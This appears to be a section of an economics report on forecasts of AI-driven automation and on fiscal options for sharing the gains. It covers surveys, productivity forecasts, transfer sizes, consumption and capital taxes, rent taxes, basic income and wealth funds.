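### When AI researchers expect full automation

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The median date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2047, as Karger and colleagues report. But participants who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a median date of 2116 for full automation.

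An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 69-year gap shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question, and makes either date a poor input for a growth model. Both dates describe when machines could do the work, but firms might take much longer to buy them. The survey is three years old and predates most of the progress reflected in later forecasts.

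### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues commissioned the newest large survey to compare public expectations with their three scenarios for 2030. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August 2026. The researchers turned each person's answers into five inputs for their model.

| Question | Median answer | Model input | Input in the substantial scenario |
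|---|---|---|---|
| How many of eight tasks will AI do as well as a professional by 2030? | Six | AI affects 44% of human tasks | 30% |
| How often will people use it for the tasks it can do? | 40% of the time | 40% | 40% |
| Will AI do the work alone or with a worker? | About half and half | 47% automation | 75% |
| How much time does AI save on a task that suits it? | About a third | 55% more productive | 57% |
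| How long will a displaced worker take to find a job in a new occupation? | About 8 months | 8 months | About 6 months |

The eight tasks range from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Korinek and colleagues calculate the first input by multiplying six-eighths by 95 percent, because some office work will stay in person, and by 62 percent, the share of work that is cognitive.

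They then ran the model separately for each respondent. In the median result, GDP in 2030 is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and labour's share is 57.2 percent, compared with 60 percent without AI. The average wage is 2.6 percent higher. The middle half of the results ranges from 3 to 19 percent for the GDP gain and from 55 to 59 percent for labour's share. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public summary, rounds the typical GDP gain up to 10 percent and says that about a tenth of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

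Nobody in the survey forecast GDP or labour's share of income. Those figures come from the model, which also uses assumptions the survey didn't ask the public about, such as how fast investors can add machines. If investors added them slowly, the wage gain implied by the public's answers could disappear, as the wage gain in the substantial scenario does.

The results also cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions the model uses. Many of the others were excluded because the survey randomly asked them about 2027 instead of 2030. But the analysis also excluded anyone who was too unsure to answer a question, so the results describe people with definite opinions about AI.

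The most doubtful step is generalizing from eight tasks to all office work. Each task counts equally, so expecting AI to win a Nobel Prize adds as much to the total as expecting it to do a small firm's bookkeeping. The survey also asked employed people how much of their working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030. Among office and professional workers, the median answer was 27 percent, while their answers about the eight tasks implied 71 percent. Using the lower figure would mean that AI could do about 17 percent of all human tasks, below even the modest scenario's 20 percent.

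People may underestimate how much of their own job AI could do, or they may know about parts of the job that are missing from a list of eight tasks. Some answers also suggest that some respondents are unfamiliar with AI. For example, 19% of adults said AI would never write routine business emails as well as a skilled professional.

In an earlier and larger survey, conducted in November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Sixty-four percent feared it would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Curing diseases such as cancer was the most popular hope, and 48 percent put it in their top three. Models that measure only output and wages therefore leave out the benefit Americans most often hope for.

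### Why economists and technologists disagree

Cunningham argues that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and largely agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Most of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth contributed 16 percent, and disagreement about which level was likely contributed only 0.3 percent.

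The second figure is tiny partly because these economists expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. With a one-point effect on growth, that 13-point gap changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. If rapid progress raised growth to 20 percent, as some models imply, the same gap would change expected growth by more than 2 points. The result describes disagreement among economists, while Cunningham's argument is also about technologists, so both could be right.

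Published forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu starts from a 2023 estimate of what language models could help with and assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs assumes that generative AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. In their AGI scenarios, Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do all of it.

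But the economists in the survey forecast growth of only 3.5 percent even when told to assume that machines surpass people at most tasks. Their most common explanation was slow adoption, since electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Bottlenecks in the tasks where machines don't surpass people could also hold growth back.

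The public expects wider adoption of AI than economists do. The median answers in the August survey imply that people will use AI for about 18 percent of all work by 2030. The economists expected AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours, or 24 percent under rapid progress. The two forecasts use different measures, but employers' and workers' actual use of AI will soon show which forecast is closer.

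### How well forecasters have done before

Economists have missed both the start and the end of a productivity boom. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) examines the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked for ten-year productivity forecasts since the early 1990s. From 1992 to 1998, the median forecast was 1.5 percent a year, but actual growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent. By 2004 the median forecast had risen to 2.5 percent, just before growth fell to 1.3 percent.

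Poor data explain part of the first mistake. Official statistics first put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent, but statisticians later revised it to 2.7 percent. Current data could be similarly misleading. Prominent economists split almost evenly three ways even on whether AI is already reducing employment, in a 2026 Wall Street Journal survey, according to Windfall Trust.

The median ten-year forecast for annual growth in output per hour rose from 1.3 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in early 2026. If AI accounted for the whole increase, it would make output per hour about 5 percent higher after ten years. Forecasters have only had ordinary technologies to learn from, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would predict the effects of full automation.

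Expectations can still improve the models, because people who expect rapid growth save less, which pushes up interest rates. Kishor finds that the long-run real interest rate implied by professional forecasts rose from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent as the productivity forecasts rose. This small increase suggests forecasters were not expecting growth close to the extreme scenario's 15 percent.

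## What fiscal models say it would take to share the gains

If AI makes the economy richer but lowers labour's share of income, a government could tax those who gain to compensate those who lose. Fiscal models estimate how much money this would take and which taxes could raise it. The amounts look affordable if AI makes the economy grow very fast, but they are much larger if the government wants to compensate particular groups of workers or give workers a constant share of a growing economy.

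### The transfer that keeps total labour income whole

Suppose output would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, with workers receiving 60 percent of it. With AI, output grows at a faster rate g, but labour's share falls. After ten years, the transfer that keeps total labour income on its no-AI path is, as a share of GDP,

transfer = 60% × (1.02 / (1 + g))^10 − labour's share.

In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok calculates how far labour's share of income can fall before workers as a group earn less than they would without AI. If AI raises growth to 5 percent a year, GDP after ten years is 34 percent above the no-AI path, so labour's share can fall to 45 percent. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent.

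The next table shows the transfer for the three views of AI that Tabarrok considers. The last column adds a stricter standard, under which workers keep 60 percent of the larger economy.

| View of AI | Yearly growth | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer to match no-AI labour income | Transfer to give workers 60% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces few workers and saves little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
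| Also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | 8.6% of GDP |
| Displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |

In the bottom row, workers receive less than a quarter of national income, but redistributing 5.3 percent of GDP would make up their whole loss because the economy is more than twice as large as it would be without AI. Tabarrok concludes that redistribution would be surprisingly manageable if AI delivers the growth that technologists expect, and very difficult if it displaces workers without much growth.

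This conclusion depends on how long the economy grows quickly before labour's share falls. If the share fell to 22.9 percent after only three years of 10 percent growth, the transfer would be 25 percent of GDP, because the economy would have had little time to grow.

Tabarrok also suggests that part of the compensation could come from abolishing federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of GDP, and replacing them with a broad consumption tax. But payroll tax revenue shrinks relative to GDP as labour's share falls. At a labour share of 22.9 percent, today's rates would raise only about 2.3 percent of GDP, so abolishing the taxes would cover less than half of the 5.3 percent.

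### Compensating the workers who lose

Tabarrok's formula treats workers as a single group, so it gives a transfer of zero in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where total labour income in 2030 is slightly above the no-AI path. But total pay in cognitive occupations is 31 percent below its no-AI path, and workers in other occupations gain slightly more than cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that holding cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead of the no-AI path.

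A smaller transfer can be harder to afford if it takes a larger share of the gain from AI. In Korinek and colleagues' earlier case where AI raises GDP by only 7.2 percent and labour income falls, compensating cognitive workers takes 84 percent of the gain. If GDP without AI is 100, the transfer is about 6, or 5.6 percent of GDP with AI, which leaves everyone else with a gain of about 1.2. In the extreme scenario, compensation takes about 12 out of a gain of 32.

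#### How the standard of fairness changes the tax

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show that the choice of standard determines whether taxes eventually rise or fall as AI improves. Their model divides workers into three groups. The first, which includes customer service staff, does work that AI can do, so firms pay these workers no more than the price of AI that does the same job. The second, which includes machine learning engineers, builds the AI, and firms elsewhere have to compete with AI companies to hire them. The third, which includes nurses, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its wages rise in line with GDP.

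In a simple version with equal numbers of replaceable workers and AI builders, both groups earn the same when firms start using AI. If AI then becomes A times as productive, the builders' wage rises by a factor of √A and the replaceable workers' wage falls by the same factor. The next table shows the tax on builders needed to meet each of two standards.

| AI productivity | Output | Replaceable workers' wage | AI builders' wage | Tax that restores replaceable workers' old pay | Tax that gives both groups the same pay |
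|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 25 | 260 | 20 | 500 | 16% | 48% |
| 100 | 505 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

In this model, the tax rate needed to keep replaceable workers at their old pay peaks at 25 percent and then falls, because the builders become so rich that a small share of their income is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising. Retraining helps the people who become builders, but it doesn't narrow the pay gap, because the gap depends only on how productive AI is.

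These tax rates are probably too low for a real economy, because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them. Much of the gain might also go to owners of chips, energy or land instead of engineers. Jackson and Kanik suggest taxing those incomes too, but a tax on chips could discourage companies from making chips.

### Whether tax revenue would hold up

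Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so a fall in labour's share could reduce their revenue just as more people needed support. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive a limit on how much a tax on wages can raise. Higher rates bring in more from each dollar of pay but also lead people to work less. If s is labour's share of income and ε is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1 percent, the most that the tax can raise, as a share of GDP, is

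s / (1 + ε × s).

With ε at 0.5, the most a tax on wages can raise is 46 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, 26 percent when it is 30 percent, and less than 10 percent when it is 10 percent. All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP, which a wage tax alone could not match once labour's share fell below about 29 percent.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, considers worries about lost tax revenue overblown. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* starts with a labour share of 57 percent and US tax revenue of $4.7 trillion. Because the economy keeps growing, labour's share would have to drop to about 52 percent within a year for revenue to fall below that level. It would then have to keep falling each year, to about 21 percent by year ten, for revenue to stay below it.

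But ITIF's growth rate is more than 4 percent a year because it includes inflation, so $4.7 trillion in revenue would buy much less after ten years. If revenue had to keep up with prices and the economy grew by 2 percent a year after inflation, labour's share would only have to fall to about 39 percent by year ten to cause a shortfall. However, ITIF leaves out any extra tax on the capital income that replaces wages, so it overstates how much revenue the government would lose as labour's share fell.

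#### Why the US budget could improve

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses official projections to estimate how AI would affect US federal debt. The Congressional Budget Office expects debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent 30 years later. If AI raises productivity growth by half a percentage point a year and everyone's income rises in proportion, GDP would be 16 percent higher than projected by then, and debt would reach only 136 percent of GDP.

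If the whole gain goes to the richest fifth of Americans instead, debt is even lower, at 126 percent. That is because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

However, most of the improvement comes from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy. In the version where everyone gains, this slower growth accounts for 30 of the 39 points by which debt is lower. Retirees' Social Security payments, for example, rise with prices but not with wages, so they would fall behind workers' incomes. Dynan and colleagues point out that over the past several decades Congress has kept most kinds of spending, apart from Social Security and health care, roughly stable relative to GDP. If it did so again, much of the improvement would disappear. New transfers would also quickly offset the improvement. Borrowing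 5 percent of GDP a year to compensate workers would add about 50 points to the debt in ten years, before counting interest and growth.

A third scenario adds job losses that affect about 2 percent of the workforce at any time, with the same GDP and roughly the same debt. Dynan and colleagues consider three ways to help these workers. Existing unemployment insurance typically replaces only about half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. Paying it for longer would give people less reason to look for work. Wage insurance would top up the pay of people who take lower-paid jobs. The government could also expand training.

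American workers who lose their jobs can lose health insurance as well as wages. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets*, which proposes cash transfers as an income floor for displaced workers, notes that most insured people under 65 get their coverage through an employer. Compensation based only on pay would leave out the value of that coverage.

### Taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood argue that as labour's share of income falls, governments should shift to taxing mainly consumption, because a consumption tax need not discourage saving. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 10 percent by investing it for a year. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the $100 buys $80 of goods today or $88 of goods next year, so waiting still pays 10 percent. With a 50 percent tax on investment income instead, it buys $100 of goods today or $105 next year, so waiting pays only 5 percent.

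A consumption tax also reaches people who live off capital. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax of 25 percent is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. If the government returns the revenue in equal payments, the tax redistributes income. Someone who spends $40,000 before tax pays $10,000, and someone who spends $400,000 pays $100,000. If each then receives $55,000, the first person gains $45,000 and the second loses $45,000.

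A consumption tax would have to take about 37.5 percent of consumer spending to raise all of today's US tax revenue. High rates encourage people to evade the tax or to do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to need different rates for different goods, and perhaps some tax on capital income.

The same reasoning applies to proposals to tax AI directly. A tax on the AI services that households buy is a consumption tax, but a tax on the robots or computing power that firms use raises the cost of producing everything else. Korinek and Lockwood therefore advise against taxing firms' use while people still do most of the consumption.

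### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax is efficient after full automation, but argue that it would not stop a few people from eventually owning everything. A rich family that reinvests nearly all its income pays little consumption tax, and its share of the country's wealth can keep growing. They also worry that the rich would wait to spend until a government lowered the tax. They favour a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes, which would spread income, ownership and the political power that comes with ownership.

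Such a tax would slow growth. In the earlier example of machines that produce 50 cents a year for each dollar they cost, the economy grows by 20 percent a year if owners invest half of output. If the tax leads them to invest only 40 percent, growth falls to 15 percent, and after 20 years output is 16 times its original level instead of 38 times. Trammell and Patel consider slower growth of this kind worth accepting for anyone who wants to limit inequality. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend themselves, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving.

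The tax would have to be global because factories that don't need workers can go almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new profits into the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after eight or nine years at a return of 5 percent, and in less than a year at a return of 100 percent.

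#### Who ends up paying

Albrecht argues that as long as production still needs people, workers would bear much of a tax on the return to capital. If savers insist on a return of 6.5 percent after tax and the government takes 20 percent of the return, capital has to earn 8.1 percent before tax. The return rises because people build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

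How much workers lose depends on how strongly savers react. The next table starts from an output of 100, of which workers receive 60, and assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Change in wages | Wages lost | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1% | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −5.3% | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | −8.4% | 5.1 | 4.5 |

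If the government gives all the revenue to workers, they gain in the first two rows but lose in the last. Albrecht thinks the last row is the one that applies to Trammell and Patel's argument, since they expect capital to accumulate without limit. An international agreement would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but not from saving less.

The objection is much weaker after full automation. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages don't depend on how many machines there are, so a tax that reduces the number of machines slows growth but doesn't lower wages. Albrecht's argument and Trammell and Patel's therefore partly apply to different periods, and a capital tax that makes sense after full automation could hurt workers if a government introduced it decades too early.

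#### When AI systems own the capital

Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already consume all they want, hold nearly all the capital and reinvest the proceeds. A consumption tax would then raise very little, and the government would have to tax capital itself. Taking more each year would slow the growth of capital and leave less to tax later.

In the simplest version of the model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future, however fast capital grows. If extra consumption loses value more quickly as people get richer (γ = 2) and capital would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed, the best rate rises to about 11 percent, because people in the future will be much richer anyway.

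### Taxing rents and promoting competition

A tax on rents avoids discouraging investment as a general capital tax does, because it takes only profits above the minimum return investors require. A cash-flow tax is one way to do this. It lets firms deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately. Suppose the rate is 50 percent and a company invests $100 million. The government in effect refunds $50 million, then takes half of whatever the project returns. If the project returns $110 million after a year, the company has put in $50 million and received $55 million, so it still earns 10 percent. If the project returns $200 million, the government gets $100 million. The government would also have to share the losses on failed projects, which is difficult to arrange. It can also be hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

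Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is currently at most about 5 percent of income. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that AI could create other sources of rent, such as satellite orbits, unique datasets and the profits of dominant AI companies.

Monopoly profits may be too small to pay for compensation when workers first need it. In Jackson and Kanik's model, replaceable workers' wages start falling as soon as firms adopt AI, but a monopolist's profits grow slowly at first. In one simulation, profits can't cover the workers' losses until AI is about six times as productive as when firms first used it. Until then, the government also has to tax the people who build AI.

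Competition policy could increase the amount available to share. A monopolist charges more for AI, so firms use less of it. This slows the fall in replaceable workers' wages but also lowers output. Jackson and Kanik find that with redistribution, all workers are better off under competition.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, describe a case in which a monopoly AI company hurts displaced workers twice, first by lowering their real wages with cheap AI and then by raising its prices. The company can charge both for access and for each use, so if a regulator capped only one fee, the company would raise the other. They find that regulating both can raise national welfare, alongside policies that help displaced workers into other jobs.

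### Paying people an income or giving them capital

A basic income would spare officials from having to decide who had lost out because of AI, but paying everyone makes it an expensive form of compensation. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, it would take 9 percent of GDP to compensate workers in cognitive occupations, which would employ 62 percent of workers if there were no AI. If every worker received the same payment, it would take about 14.5 percent of GDP to get that much to cognitive workers. Even then, people who had lost their jobs would get too little and many others would get too much.

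Some economists would rather subsidise jobs than pay people whether or not they work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which finds that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job, such as the structure it gives to daily life.

With a public wealth fund, the government owns capital and uses the returns to pay for services or equal dividends. The fund would need assets worth 108 percent of GDP, about a quarter of the country's capital, to pay out 9 percent of GDP a year at the extreme scenario's 8.3 percent return. A fund that paid out its whole return would shrink relative to an economy growing by 15 percent a year.

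Universal basic capital would instead give each person their own shares. People would depend less on each year's government budget, but they could also sell their shares and be left with nothing to live on. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend their capital, because without wages a family could never rebuild it. They also suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money, so that they could earn returns closer to those of the rich.

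Korinek and Lockwood recommend starting both kinds of ownership before AI has transformed the economy, as insurance. If AI turns out to matter less than expected, the government still owns ordinary shares. But a fund that buys at market prices pays for the growth investors already expect, so it makes unusually large profits only if AI companies exceed those expectations. To give people more, the government would have to obtain shares for less than they are worth, which amounts to taxing the existing owners.

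### What AI companies propose

AI companies have called for higher taxes on capital. Jackson and Kanik quote a 2026 OpenAI proposal to rely more on taxes on corporate income and on capital gains "at the top", or on measures aimed at sustained returns from AI. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that a solution would "involve taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies.

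One of OpenAI's ideas, a tax on unusually high AI profits, comes close to a tax on rents. Another, a higher corporate tax, could also fall on the normal return to investment, and Albrecht's objection would then apply. ITIF opposes shifting taxes towards capital because it expects that companies would then invest less in AI and research, and that the United States would lose ground to China.

The Anthropic Institute's working paper lists retraining, income support, universal basic capital and universal basic income as possible responses, but doesn't choose between them. Academic research in this field also has links to AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and say the company had no input into their analysis.

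Companies could also voluntarily commit to sharing exceptionally large profits, which Korinek and Lockwood list among the steps to take in advance. Spill's *The politics of jobless prosperity* expresses doubt that voluntary redistribution by AI companies can work, because powerful groups have usually agreed to share wealth only under pressure.

### Whether governments would do it

Korinek and colleagues find no precedent for transfers as large as 9 percent of GDP in response to new technology, and workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports received little compensation. Dynan and colleagues note that recent US expansions of public health insurance and tax credits reduced inequality, while the tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and the benefit cuts of 2025 increased it. Greater wealth doesn't seem to make voters more willing to pay higher taxes. The median American's income has risen by more than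 50 percent after inflation in half a century, yet there is little public support for tax increases.

Tax systems have changed greatly before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists as examples the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax in the early twentieth, and value added taxes later. Each followed a major economic shift, sometimes belatedly. A similar delay would do more harm with AI if labour's share fell within a few years, because the transfers needed are largest when that fall comes before the economic growth.

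Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work and new businesses, and this reason disappears once machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. But a government with a robotic army would depend less on popular support.

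In Wossnig's model, when a country imports its AI, most of the gain can go to foreign owners, who spend it in their own countries and so don't pay the importing country's consumption tax. The importing country could tax the AI services its people buy, but those buyers might end up paying much of the tax through higher prices.

A global capital tax would avoid some of these problems, but every country would have a strong incentive to stay out of it. Today's tax havens have small economies because they have few workers, so other countries can punish them without much harm to themselves. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough robot factories could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Trammell and Patel warn that it might then be able to threaten any country that tried to sanction it.
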